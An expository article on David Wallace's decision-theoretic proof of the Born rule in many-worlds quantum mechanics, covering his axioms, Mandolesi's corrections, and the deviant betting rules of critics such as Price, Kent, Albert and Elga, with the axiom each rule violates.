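# David Wallace's deviant betting rules and the derivation of the Born rule in many-worlds quantum mechanics

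## Betting in a branching universe: Wallace's axioms and proof

The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett III proposed in 1957, is quantum mechanics without the collapse of the quantum state. On this view, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and each branch contains a version of the person who made the measurement. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, report that many-worlds is by a wide margin the most popular realist interpretation among surveyed physicists. It also has a long-standing difficulty with probability. Physicists test quantum theory by checking its predictions of how often each result occurs, and it is hard to see what those predictions could mean if every result occurs every time.

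The philosopher of physics David Wallace has argued that quantum theory's predictions are still a good guide to action if the world branches. According to his proof, an agent who knows that the world branches, and whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, must bet as if the theory's probabilities were ordinary ones. Critics have replied with deviant rules, which are ways of betting that conflict with Wallace's conclusion but seem, at first sight, just as reasonable. If his proof is valid, each deviant rule must violate at least one axiom.

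### Branches and weights

Measure the spin of a suitable atom along a vertical axis and the result is either up or down. Before the measurement the atom can be in a superposition of the two, which physicists write as

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩.

The numbers a and b are amplitudes. They may be complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to one. Now bring in a detector that reads "up" whenever it meets an atom with spin up and "down" whenever it meets an atom with spin down. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, is linear: it acts on each part of a superposition as though the other parts were absent. So when the detector meets an atom in the superposition, the outcome is

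a|up; detector reads "up"⟩ + b|down; detector reads "down"⟩.

An experimenter who looks at the detector joins the superposition in the same way, so one version of her sees "up" and another sees "down". In the textbook account, a collapse then removes one of the two terms at random. Everett left out the collapse, so both terms remain.

Each term is a branch, a part of the quantum state that behaves like a separate, nearly classical world. As the detector and the experimenter interact with their surroundings, decoherence makes interference between the terms negligible, so each evolves as if it were alone. The later versions of the experimenter are her successors.

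The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude. If a is √(2/3) and b is √(1/3), the "up" branch has weight 2/3 and the "down" branch 1/3. The Born rule equates the probability of an outcome with its weight.

Wallace calls the two questions that arise here the incoherence problem and the quantitative problem. The first is how there can be any probability at all if every outcome is certain to occur. The second is why probability, if it does exist, should equal the weight. Weights add up to one and otherwise obey the mathematical rules for probabilities, but so do plenty of other quantities, so this doesn't answer the questions. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace (2005) illustrates the point with a nonsense word. Anyone can declare that the "sqwerdleflunkicity" of an outcome equals its weight, but this is uninformative until someone explains what sqwerdleflunkicity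 is.

Frequencies don't obviously help either. Over a long run of measurements, the branches whose frequencies differ greatly from the Born rule's predictions have a tiny total weight. But those branches exist, and neglecting them because of their tiny weight already assumes that low weight means low probability. In 2026 Adlam and Barandes argued that many-worlds gives no ground for expecting future records to fit the Born rule, because every possible sequence of records occurs. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) defends the opposite view, arguing in part that a theory with random collapse also has to postulate its probability law and then test it against the records.

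### What ordinary decision theory postulates

Wallace approaches both questions through betting. Take an ordinary coin first, and suppose someone offers an agent an even bet of five dollars on heads. Decision theory needs a probability for each result and a utility for each payoff, that is, a number V measuring how much the agent values it. She should accept the bet if

Pr(heads) × V(+$5) + Pr(tails) × V(−$5) > V($0).

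The left-hand side is the bet's expected utility. The scale of utility comes from an agent's preferences. An agent values one reward twice as much as another if they are indifferent between a 50% chance of the larger and the certainty of the smaller. Utility is different from money, so it can be rational to refuse to stake your house on a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning Microsoft.

The standard argument for maximising expected utility, rather than, say, the utility of the worst possible result, relies on a representation theorem. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, then there is a probability function and a utility function such that she always prefers the bet with the higher expected utility. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Anyone whose preferences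 can't be represented this way violates at least one of the conditions.

Savage's theorem gives an agent a probability function but doesn't determine which one. An agent who gives an apparently fair coin a 99% probability of landing heads can satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Most decision theorists fill this gap by postulating, rather than deriving, what the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, which in its simplest form is that someone who knows the objective chance of an event to be p should have confidence p that it will happen. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, points out that critics who ask many-worlds to justify its probability rule are therefore asking for something ordinary probability theory doesn't provide either. He goes further and claims that in many-worlds the link between weight and rational betting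 is a theorem.

The strategy comes from the physicist David Deutsch. His *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999) imagines a player who accepts quantum theory without its probability rule, and decision theory without anything that refers to probability. She plays a game on a system with two equal amplitudes, and receives a payoff of utility x₁ or x₂ according to the result. If the game is worth V to her, then acting as banker, so that she pays out instead of receiving, must be worth −V. If the banker also receives a fixed bonus of x₁ + x₂, her position is worth x₁ + x₂ − V. She now ends up with x₂ where she would have paid x₁, and with x₁ where she would have paid x₂. This is the original game again, an equal superposition of the same two payoffs, so V = x₁ + x₂ − V, and the game is worth the average of its payoffs. Deutsch described the argument as deriving a "tends to" from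 a "does", and extended it to unequal amplitudes by splitting outcomes into equal pieces.

Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that the derivation contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace defended it, and pointed out that it tacitly assumes the player cares only about which quantity she measures and on what state, not about how the apparatus carries out the measurement. In his own formal version, which appeared in the 2009 preprint and in his book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), this assumption follows from the axioms. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael, in their *Essay Review*, called the book a high point of two decades of work on Everett. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that principles of rationality can give no reason to treat weights as probabilities.

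### The ten axioms

Wallace's agent knows that many-worlds is true, and she knows the quantum state of her branch, or at least the weights that each measurement will produce. Preparing an atom, measuring it and paying out on the result are all physical processes, so the whole sequence counts as a single act. Mathematically, an act is a unitary transformation, the kind of change that the Schrödinger equation generates, and it preserves total weight. The agent ranks the acts open to her. She has the usual reason to care how they turn out, since people generally act for the benefit of their future selves, and on Wallace's view each of her successors is related to her as any person's future self is to that person.

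States that differ only microscopically belong to the same macrostate. A reward is a set of macrostates among which the agent has no preference. For example, a million dollars is the same reward whatever the colour of the cheque.

Four axioms concern which acts are available.

- *Reward availability*: the agent can always choose an act that gives any chosen reward to all her successors. In the formal version she can also assign different rewards to different branches.
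- *Branching availability*: for any list of positive numbers that add up to one, she can split her branch into branches with those relative weights, and leave the reward as it was.
- *Erasure*: for any two states with the same reward, there is an act available at one and an act available at the other that lead to exactly the same final state, still with that reward.
- *Problem continuity*: if an act is available, so is every act sufficiently similar to it.

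Six more constrain her preferences.

- *Ordering*: she can rank all the available acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive.
- *Diachronic consistency*: suppose that after some act, every successor would be at least as happy to do one thing next as another. Then the agent now ranks the act followed by the one at least as high as the act followed by the other. If in addition some successor whose fate matters to her has a strict preference, so does she.
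- *Macrostate indifference*: she does not care about microscopic differences within a macrostate.
- *Branching indifference*: she does not care about splitting that leaves every successor's reward unchanged.
- *State supervenience*: her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
- *Solution continuity*: if she prefers one act to another, sufficiently small changes to either do not alter the preference.

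None of the six rationality axioms mentions probability or weight. Weight does appear in the branching availability axiom, but only as a physical quantity that measurements can divide.

### From equal amplitudes to the Born rule

Suppose an atom has equal amplitudes for up and down. In game A the agent receives a prize if the result is up, and in game B she receives the same prize if it is down. The games end in these states:

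A: √½ |up; prize⟩ + √½ |down; nothing⟩

B: √½ |down; prize⟩ + √½ |up; nothing⟩

The states differ, because the winner in A has a record of "up" and the winner in B has a record of "down". By *erasure*, however, there is something each winner can do to destroy her record such that both finish in exactly the same state. The losers can do likewise. Either game, followed by the appropriate erasures, then leads to

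√½ |erased; prize⟩ + √½ |erased; nothing⟩.

Erasure changes no successor's reward, so *branching indifference* implies that each successor is indifferent to performing it. (Wallace needs this axiom here because erasing a record may itself cause some splitting.) *Diachronic consistency* then implies that the original agent is indifferent between A and A with erasure, and likewise between B and B with erasure. The two games with erasure produce the same physical state, so *state supervenience* implies that she is indifferent between those as well. Indifference is transitive by *ordering*, so she is indifferent between A and B.

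A real erasure would leave microscopic traces. Wallace's 2005 paper allows for this by letting the erasure end in any of a vast number of states that the agent cannot tell apart. She might reach the same set of states from A as from B, and she doesn't care which of them she gets.

The argument stops working when the branches have unequal weights. If "up" has a weight of 0.7, game A with erasure leaves the prize on a branch of weight 0.7, and game B leaves it on a branch of weight 0.3. No unitary transformation can remove this difference, so the agent can erase anything she doesn't care about except the weights.

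The argument also relies on both results being real. If only one result were going to occur, Wallace argues, there would be a further fact about which one, and an agent who knew it would bet accordingly, however symmetrical the amplitudes were. A die's faces, for example, are symmetrical, but in a deterministic classical world its initial conditions have to break the symmetry for it to land on one particular face. In many-worlds there is no unique result, so nothing has to break the symmetry.

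When the weights are unequal, the proof first splits a branch so that all the branches have equal weight. In game C, the agent wins the prize on "up", which has weight 2/3. Game D uses a system with three possible results, each of weight 1/3, and awards the prize on two of them. The total weight of the prize is the same in both games, but C has one winning branch and D has two. *Branching availability* lets the winner in C make a further measurement that splits her branch into two of weight 1/3, both still with the prize. (Wallace's informal presentation attributes this split to erasure, but the formal proof uses branching availability.) *Branching indifference* implies that she doesn't mind doing so, and *diachronic consistency* implies that the original agent doesn't mind either. C now has three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with the prize, as D does. *Erasure*, *branching indifference*,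 *diachronic consistency*, *state supervenience* and *ordering* then give indifference between C and D, as they did between A and B.

Deutsch had to treat rational weights first and reach other weights by a limiting argument. Wallace's formal proof handles all weights at once by cross-splitting. Suppose the prize has total weight 0.6 in each of two acts, but one act spreads it over branches of 0.2 and 0.4, and the other over two branches of 0.3. Halving the branches of 0.2 and 0.4 gives two branches of 0.1 and two of 0.2. Splitting each branch of 0.3 in the ratio of one to two gives the same set of weights. Erasure can then match the winning branches pair by pair. The general result, called the equivalence lemma, is that the agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same weight to each reward.

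The argument so far shows only when the agent is indifferent between acts. To derive preferences, Wallace first shows that she disregards a branch only if its weight is zero. Suppose she disregarded a branch of weight 0.3. She would then disregard any part of it, including a part of weight 1/4, and by the equivalence lemma she would disregard every branch of weight 1/4. But by *branching availability* she can divide her whole future into four branches of weight 1/4, so she would not care what happened to any of her successors.

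Wallace next shows that when two acts offer only a better and a worse reward, the agent prefers the act with more weight on the better one. For example, one act might give the better reward a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.6. By *branching availability* and *reward availability*, both acts can be built from branches of weight 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so that they differ only in the reward on the 0.1 branch. The agent's successor on that branch prefers the better reward, and her other successors get the same reward either way, so the strict part of *diachronic consistency* implies that she prefers the first act.

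The rest is a standard construction in decision theory. Give the best reward utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For a reward in between, find the weight at which the agent is indifferent between having it in every branch and having the best reward on that weight and the worst on the remainder. That weight is the middle reward's utility; let it be 0.6. The two continuity axioms, *problem continuity* and *solution continuity*, make sure that this procedure works, by ruling out rewards that are infinitely or infinitesimally better than others. (They also extend the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible rewards.)

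Now consider an act that gives the best reward weight 0.2, the worst 0.3 and the middle one 0.5. A successor with the middle reward would be indifferent to swapping it for a game that pays the best reward on 0.6 of her weight and the worst on 0.4. *Branching availability* and *reward availability* guarantee that such a game exists. By *diachronic consistency* the original agent is indifferent to the swap too. After it, the weights are:

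best reward: 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5

worst reward: 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

The act is therefore worth 0.5, which is its expected utility with weights in place of probabilities: (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5. Every act with finitely many rewards reduces in the same way to a mixture of the best and worst rewards, and the agent prefers the mixture with more weight on the best.

This gives Wallace's Born rule theorem, which states that an agent who satisfies the axioms prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, calculated with the weights. She would make the same bets as someone who believes in a single random world and applies the Principal Principle to the Born rule's probabilities. Wallace also describes a small mathematical model that satisfies all the axioms, so they are at least consistent with one another.

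### Mandolesi's repairs

Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, rebuilt the proof step by step from the version in the 2012 book. He found it mostly correct, with several faults that he thought could plausibly be repaired.

The most interesting fault is in the argument about disregarded branches, which goes from "she disregards each of these four branches" to "she disregards all four together". In classical decision theory, one can justify this step by combining two acts, so that the agent follows one act in one event and the other in a different event. In quantum mechanics the combined act may not be unitary, and then it does not represent a possible physical process. Mandolesi suggests defining a disregarded branch as one of zero weight. This saves the rest of the proof, but it makes the requirement that the agent care about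 every branch of nonzero weight part of the diachronic consistency axiom, whereas Wallace had hoped to prove it.

His other corrections are more routine:

- Erasure has to require that the two initial state vectors have equal length, since unitary transformations preserve length. A background condition that keeps branches from merging also lacked a hypothesis, namely that the branches are separate to begin with.
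- Wallace's suggested way of ranking rewards, by means of macrostate indifference, does not seem to work. Mandolesi obtains the ranking from the equivalence lemma, after which the proof has no need of macrostate indifference at all.
- At one point Wallace needs an act very close to a given one but with slightly different weights. He cites branching and reward availability, when it takes problem continuity to supply the act.
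- Mandolesi adds an axiom of nondegeneracy, that the agent strictly prefers some act to some other. An agent who is indifferent to everything fits the theorem trivially, and would fit it equally well with any other numbers in place of the weights.

Mandolesi also declines to call the result a Born rule theorem, because it shows how much each branch counts in the agent's decisions and he doubts that this amounts to a probability. A teacher who gives one test more weight in the final grade does not think that test more likely to take place. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has similarly proposed reading the weights as a measure of how much to care about each successor. Deutsch, however, takes betting by the Born rule to be the effective meaning of the probability statement. As Blackshaw and Franklin reconstruct Wallace's position, chance is whatever plays the role described in the Principal Principle,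 so weights that rationally fix an agent's confidence are chances.

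## The deviant betting rules and the axiom each one breaks

In the 2009 preprint, Wallace went through the main deviant rules proposed by then to show which axioms they break. Several of these rules had been raised only in seminars and conversation. The critics argue that if nothing is wrong with, say, favouring one's successors who weigh more, then the Born rule is not the only rational way to bet. They mostly don't recommend the deviant rules themselves.

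According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, chapter 5 of *The Emergent Multiverse* ends with the same exercise and reaches the same verdict on branch counting. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael add that Wallace's general objection in the book to agents who break the axioms is that their strategies depend on artefacts of the mathematical model rather than on the physical situation. This objection fits some of the rules much better than others.

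### Rules with the wrong probabilities

The most familiar deviant rule is branch counting. If there are N branches, the agent gives each a probability of 1/N and maximises expected utility with those probabilities. The reasoning is that every branch contains a copy of the agent and no copy can detect its branch's weight, so the weights shouldn't matter to her. People have reinvented the rule many times, and Wallace thinks the physicist Neill Graham may have been the first to propose it, in 1973.

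Suppose a spin measurement leads to a prize of utility r on "up" and nothing on "down". There are two branches, so a branch counter values the bet at r/2. If the winner then makes a second two-outcome measurement with nothing at stake, there are three branches, two of them with the prize, so the branch counter values the bet at 2r/3. But the winner has the prize either way, so by *branching indifference* she doesn't care whether she makes the second measurement. By *diachronic consistency*, the original agent shouldn't care either.

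Wallace concludes that branch counting violates the two axioms in combination. Which one fails depends on the version of the rule. If the agent averages utilities over branches, the winner is indifferent to the idle measurement, because the average over her own future is r however many branches it contains. This agent violates *diachronic consistency*. If the agent adds up utilities instead, the winner wants the extra branch as much as the original agent does, which violates *branching indifference*.

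Wallace also has a more basic objection: physics doesn't define a number of branches to count. Wilson (2013), in *Demystifying the multiverse*, quotes Wallace's book as saying "there is no such thing as the number of branches". Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, describes an agent who avoids this problem by choosing the mathematical division into histories she finds prettiest and using it to count. Kent accepts that she breaks *branching indifference*, but considers her choice as defensible as any other.

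In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the philosopher Price (2008) suggests that an egalitarian need not count branches at all. She could hold that every outcome has the same kind of claim on her, and refuse to compare outcomes numerically. Price doesn't turn this into a full ranking of acts, but on the simplest reading the egalitarian looks only at which rewards occur on at least one branch. Then she won't care whether a branch of weight 0.1 gets the better or the worse of two rewards, so long as both occur on other branches. Her successor on that branch will care, so she breaks the strict clause of *diachronic consistency*.

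The philosopher David Albert's fatness rule keeps the weights but multiplies each by the agent's mass in that branch, then rescales so that the results add up to one. Albert's joke is that an agent should care more about branches where she is fatter because there is more of her there. With two branches of equal weight and successors of 120 kg and 80 kg, the heavier successor counts for

(0.5 × 120) / (0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80) = 0.6.

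Weighting successors by their mass breaks *diachronic consistency*. Suppose both successors weigh 80 kg and one of them has a prize worth r, so the bet is worth r/2. If the winner then eats enough to reach 120 kg, the bet is worth 0.6r. Albert stipulates that the agent has no preference about her own mass, so the winner doesn't care whether she gains the weight. But the original agent wants the winner to gain it and the loser to diet. Wallace imagines her hiring minders to enforce eating plans that her successors will resist. The complaint about artefacts doesn't apply here, since a person's mass is a genuine physical quantity.

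*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that the classical principle of consistency over time requires only that an agent's preferences stay the same, whereas Wallace's axiom requires much more. This seems right about the fatness rule. The agent and all her successors follow the same rule throughout, but they disagree because each successor averages only over her own future, so the mass of the other successors no longer enters her calculation. Mandolesi separates the two ideas in the axiom and calls the requirement that a ranking of acts should agree with the rankings within each branch "branch independence". The fatness rule violates branch independence even though nobody's preferences change.

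Under the fake-state rule, which Wallace had met many times in conversation, the agent applies the Born rule to a state other than the real one. Suppose an atom has equal amplitudes for up and down, but the agent calculates with a fake state in which "up" has weight 0.9. She can bet on "up" directly, or first swap up and down and then bet on "up". The swap changes the fake state but not the real one, so she gives the prize a probability of 0.9 if she bets directly and 0.1 if she swaps first. She therefore prefers one act to the other even though both end in the same physical state, which violates *state supervenience*.

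Kent's "value teleologist" is a similar agent who picks a final state for the universe and bets by probabilities conditional on it. She cares about events on that condition, but doesn't believe that the universe will end that way. Kent notes that she can break *macrostate indifference*, because two microscopic arrangements within one macrostate may be related differently to her chosen ending.

Contextual rules give an outcome different probabilities depending on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. By Gleason's theorem, quantum probabilities that don't depend on context must be the Born rule's probabilities for some state, so a critic may suspect that the decision theory is only a disguised assumption that context doesn't matter. Wallace names Hemmo and Pitowsky as forceful advocates of this objection.

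Wallace argues that contextual rules break *state supervenience*, because what a device measures depends partly on the experimenter's interests. When a magnet deflects atoms up or down according to their spin, an experimenter can describe the process as a measurement of either spin or position. An agent who values a bet differently under the two descriptions assigns two values to the same physical act, which state supervenience forbids.

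The case is harder if the second measurement needs extra apparatus and leaves an extra record. The final states then differ, so *state supervenience* alone does not show that the agent must be indifferent between the two processes. Wallace therefore relies on the main argument of the proof, that the agent can turn both processes into the same act by steps to which she is indifferent, such as erasing records. He had found that Deutsch's proof tacitly assumed indifference between the two processes, an assumption he calls measurement neutrality. His own 2003 version still had to assume it openly, as *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) points out.

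### Rules that do not maximise expected utility

Price disagrees with Wallace more deeply. He thinks that choosing between acts in a branching world is like distributing goods among a group of people, and that under ordinary morality, small benefits to some people can't outweigh a large harm to another.

He illustrates this by imagining that he has lost his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A surgeon can copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk of leaving him with no legs. That risk seems worth taking. He then learns that the clinic will copy his whole body, remove the good leg from the copy, and leave a legless twin to wake up in another ward. This makes him much less willing to go ahead, and learning that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't help.

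Wallace finds the rule underspecified and considers two ways to complete it. In the first, an agent might come to regard harms as much worse than she used to. Suppose an act brings a gain of 10 to most successors and a harm to the rest. If the harm counts as −10, she accepts the act whenever the harmed successors' total weight is below one half. If she comes to count it as −1000, she accepts only when that weight is below about 1%. Her utilities have changed, but she still follows the Born rule.

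Alternatively, she might refuse to accept the harm at any weight. Then, however small w is, she prefers a mediocre reward to an act that gives a good reward everywhere except on a branch of weight w, where the harm occurs. As w shrinks, this act becomes arbitrarily similar to one that gives the good reward everywhere, which she prefers to the mediocre reward, so she breaks *solution continuity*. Wallace thinks the physical case for continuity is close to unassailable, but he also says that little depends on it, because more elaborate mathematics could extend the Born rule to cover infinite utilities.

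Another of Price's examples fits neither reading. A parent can leave $1000 to each of seven children, or $1100 to six of them and $1000 to the last. No child does worse under the second will and six do better, but many people would call it the worse choice because it is unjust. If we replace the children with seven successors on branches of equal weight, a preference for equality breaks the strict clause of *diachronic consistency*. No adjustment to the utility of money can reproduce this preference, because the unequal act has the higher expected utility as long as more money is better.

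Price is more tolerant of unequal good luck. He suggests that a believer in many-worlds might play the lottery, at trivial cost to most of her descendants, to guarantee that one of them wins the jackpot. The "Optimist" in *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009) takes this to the extreme and cares only about the best-off successor. If one successor will receive $100, the Optimist doesn't mind whether the others get $50 or nothing. Those other successors do mind, so the rule breaks the strict clause of *diachronic consistency*. It also breaks *solution continuity*, because the Optimist prefers $90 for everyone to $80 for everyone, but reverses that preference if a branch with a weight of one in a billion in the second option gets $100 instead of $80.

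Kent's "future self elitist" also puts the best-off successor first, but settles ties by the total weight of the best-off branches, then by the next-best reward, and so on. This fixes the first fault but not the second. With a finite list of rewards, the elitist in effect follows the Born rule with each reward infinitely more valuable than the one below it. Kent's "Price-Rawlsian" works in the opposite order, starting from the worst-off successor. Wallace's remark about infinite utilities therefore applies to both rules, and they depart less from the Born rule than they appear to.

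Two more of Kent's rules don't involve infinities. In the first, an agent ranks acts by how well her successor at a fixed percentile does. Kent considers an offer of money for standing in a radiation field. Suppose the risk of death is 0.1% per second and the agent looks at the successor a tenth of the way up from the worst off. That successor survives a single second and gets the money, so the agent accepts, and she would accept again each second for the same reason. But she would refuse a contract for a full hour, because about 97% of the weight would go to branches where she dies. Kent concedes that this conflict gives some reason to require *diachronic consistency*, but thinks the rule is workable for separate decisions once the agent has fixed a timescale. The rule also breaks *solution continuity*.

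The other agent holds an imaginary vote among her successors, ranked from worst off to best off. Suppose three acts give the following utilities on branches of equal weight:

| Act | Worst off | Middle | Best off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 8 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, which breaks *ordering*.

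The philosopher Adam Elga proposed the variety rule in a seminar in 2004. For example, a student prefers physics to history but likes both, and would most like to study physics in one branch and history in the other. The Born rule applied to the values of physics and history alone can't produce this preference, because an average of two utilities can't exceed the larger one.

Wallace asks why the history student wouldn't switch to physics, since switching wouldn't harm her counterpart. If she would switch, the original agent wants something that her successor will undo, which violates *diachronic consistency*. If she wouldn't, she must value history chosen by the branching process more than history itself, and the two are different rewards. The same applies to someone in a single world who lets a coin decide because she finds it comforting. Kent sides with Elga, arguing that he can think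 it good for the future to contain him both as a king and as a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would become a king if he could.

Two other proposals challenge the whole idea of a correct rule. The philosopher Tim Maudlin suggested in seminars that any transitive ranking of acts should be rational, because many-worlds is deterministic and, on his account, deterministic decision theory has only one axiom, transitivity. His proposal breaks no particular axiom, but it makes all the rationality axioms except *ordering* optional. Wallace replies that even deterministic decision theory needs more than transitivity. For example, an agent's plans have to be consistent over time, and she shouldn't rank the same state of affairs differently when it is described differently.

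The opposite view, which Wallace calls "curl up and die", is that no strategy is rational in a branching world. Wallace answers that the Born rule is available, so a critic has to say what is wrong with it. Hemmo and Pitowsky try to do this by arguing that no strategy can be rational if the agent knows in advance that it will mislead some of her successors. Successors who see freak runs of results will indeed draw the wrong conclusions about what they are measuring.

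Wallace compares this to a government that admits to watching one person in ten million, while its critics allege that it watches tens of thousands. Anyone in Britain who discovers that she is being watched should conclude that the government is lying. This reasoning is sound even though everybody knows beforehand that, if the government is telling the truth, five or six people will reason this way and be wrong. The comparison shows that the objection fails as a general principle, but it relies on the assumption that the unlucky cases deserve little attention, which the Born rule is supposed to establish in many-worlds.

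### Redescribing the rewards

Wallace deals with part of Price's proposal, and part of Elga's, by changing the values he attributes to the agent until her behaviour fits the Born rule. If this always worked, nobody would ever break the axioms, and the theorem would rule nothing out.

An agent who wins a prize on "up" may also care about keeping the record of that result. If the reward is just the prize, erasing the record doesn't change the reward, so her reluctance to erase it breaks *branching indifference*. If the reward also includes the record of "up", her reluctance breaks no axiom. But a game that pays the prize on "down" then offers her a different reward, so Wallace's proof no longer shows that she should be indifferent between the two games when the weights are equal.

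Wallace concedes that decision theory wouldn't work if the value of every outcome depended sensitively on how it came about, because the same reward has to be available through different acts. His *reward availability* axiom requires that the agent be able to give any reward to all her successors. She can't give them "history, as chosen by the branching process" where there was no such process, and she can't give every one of them "$1000 while six others get $1100". An agent who puts enough of the circumstances into her rewards can therefore avoid the charge of irrationality, but the theorem no longer applies to her, so it gives her no reason to bet by the weights.

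The redescription also has to match what the agent and her successors would choose. At a 2007 conference, someone asked Albert why fatness wasn't simply part of the payoff (*Transcript discussion Albert*, 2007). He proposed a test without branching, in which one button will certainly make the agent fat and another will certainly make her thin. If she is indifferent between them, then mass is not something she wants, and it enters her decisions the way a probability does. The philosopher David Papineau drew a similar distinction between the caring that goes with wanting, which is up to each person, and the caring that goes with expecting, which should fit the facts.

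Kent points out that one can always restate "this branch matters N times as much" as "utilities in this branch are N times as large". If we multiply the fatness agent's utilities by her mass and stop rescaling the weights, she becomes a Born-rule agent. But a prize worth r to her is now worth 120r at 120 kg and 80r at 80 kg, so she will press the button that makes her fat. Albert's agent has no preference between the buttons, so the restatement changes her preferences. Restating weights as utilities doesn't defend the averaging branch counter either, because her winning successor doesn't want the idle measurement.

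So the axioms exclude agents whose preferences among certainties are fixed and whose bets conflict with those preferences. They are much less persuasive against an agent who cares about the pattern of outcomes across branches. Price argues that the axioms beg the question against her, since they assume that everything of value lies within single branches. In his view, many-worlds gives people something new to care about, the whole branching state, and the Born rule is only one possible preference among such states.

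| Rule | Axiom broken |
|---|---|
| Branch counting, averaging over branches | Diachronic consistency |
| Branch counting, adding up over branches | Branching indifference |
| Equal claims without counting | Diachronic consistency (strict clause) |
| Fatness | Diachronic consistency |
| Fake state | State supervenience |
| Chosen final state | Macrostate indifference |
| Contextual rules, for a single physical process | State supervenience |
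| Distributive justice: no harm at any weight | Solution continuity |
| Distributive justice: harms count for more | None |
| Distributive justice: equality for its own sake | Diachronic consistency (strict clause) |
| Best-off successor only | Diachronic consistency (strict clause); solution continuity |
| Best-off or worst-off first, with ties settled | Solution continuity |
| Fixed percentile | Diachronic consistency; solution continuity |
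| Vote among successors | Ordering |
| Variety | Diachronic consistency, or none if the process is part of the reward |
| Keeping the record | Branching indifference, or none if the record is part of the reward |
| Anything goes | None in particular; makes all but ordering optional |
| Curl up and die | None; denies that any ranking is rational |

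## Whether a rational agent must accept the axioms

Showing that a deviant rule breaks an axiom counts against the rule only if a rational agent has to obey the axiom. Wallace calls his six constraints on preference "rationality axioms", but Mandolesi objects, in the second part of his analysis, that the name doesn't show that a rational agent must obey them. The axioms of ordinary decision theory have independent support, because they seem right on reflection and people who follow them tend to do better in the long run. Neither kind of support carries over easily to a branching world. Intuition may be a poor guide there, and the claim that Born-rule agents do better in the long run requires some way to show that the branches where they do well outweigh the others.

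*Ordering* is the easiest axiom to defend. Maudlin keeps it when he drops everything else, and Mandolesi finds it reasonable enough.

### Branching indifference

One of Wallace's defences is that nobody could act on a preference about branching itself, because branching happens constantly and everywhere, whatever anyone does. He compares such a preference to that of a man who says he wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. The man can do nothing to bring this about, so he will choose partners by other criteria, which arguably reflect his real desires.

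Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, replies that this works only if no available act leads to more branching than any other. That may be false, because chaotic processes are a major source of decoherence, and choices that affect them could also affect the amount of branching. We might then have a reason to care how much branching our choices cause. Suppose God offered to create copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe, full of reasonably happy people. Many theories of population ethics imply that we would have reason to accept, and it isn't obvious why copies in other branches should matter less.

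Wallace relies more heavily on the claim that there is no number of branches to care about. If we draw the boundaries between branches more finely, the number goes up until interference between them stops being negligible, but there is no exact point at which this happens. Wilson agrees that if claims about the number of branches are never true, branching indifference follows. He rejects that premise because it would mean that the question of how many people there are, counting every branch, has no true answer either. He prefers to say that the number is indeterminate and that people can care about indeterminate things, just as a man can want not to be bald even though no particular hair marks the boundary.

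Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* goes further and defends a form of branch counting. The rule, indexed branch counting, applies only when an agent looks at the result. For example, a spin measurement might be followed by an irrelevant second measurement on the "up" branch. Under the rule, if she looks right after the first measurement, her credence in "up" should be 1/2. If she waits until the second is over, it should be 2/3, because two of the three branches she might be on have "up".

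Khawaja's argument uses exchangeability, the principle that probabilities should depend on how often each result occurs and not on the order of the results. There are six ways to place three observers on the three branches, one on each, and in all six, two observers see "up". Khawaja concludes that the agent, who is one of the observers, should give each arrangement a credence of 1/6. The agent is on any particular branch in two of the six arrangements, so her credence should be 1/3 for each branch and 2/3 for "up".

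However, exchangeability is normally a judgement about a particular case. It suits repeated tosses of one coin, but not a series of daily temperatures, where the order matters. Anyone who thinks that weight matters will deny that moving an observer from a heavy branch to a light one leaves everything relevant the same. Khawaja also argues that indexed counting makes credences as accurate as possible across the agent's successors, but this too assumes that successors count equally whatever their weight. If we measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth, the best credence in the example is 2/3 when each successor counts equally, but it is the weight of "up" when we count successors by weight.

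An agent who bets by indexed counting still conflicts with Wallace's axioms. If she plans to keep her eyes shut, an idle measurement on the winning branch raises the value of her bet, as it does for a naive branch counter. Khawaja answers that exchangeability has a better claim to be a requirement of rationality than branching indifference does.

Khawaja's reply about vagueness is a stronger objection to Wallace. The chances in statistical mechanics may be vague too, since they depend on the early universe having had "low" entropy, and physicists use them anyway. If the acceptable ways of drawing branches put the share with "up" between 0.6 and 0.7, the agent could hold a credence spread over that range, which would still conflict with the Born rule's exact figure. So vagueness alone doesn't rule out branch counting. But if the shares ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, counting would give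 her almost no guidance, and we can learn how wide the range is only from physics.

The philosopher Simon Saunders has tried to reconcile the two sides by dividing the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude, so that counting them yields the Born rule. Khawaja objects that decoherence separates branches where interference is small, and that this process does not make their amplitudes equal.

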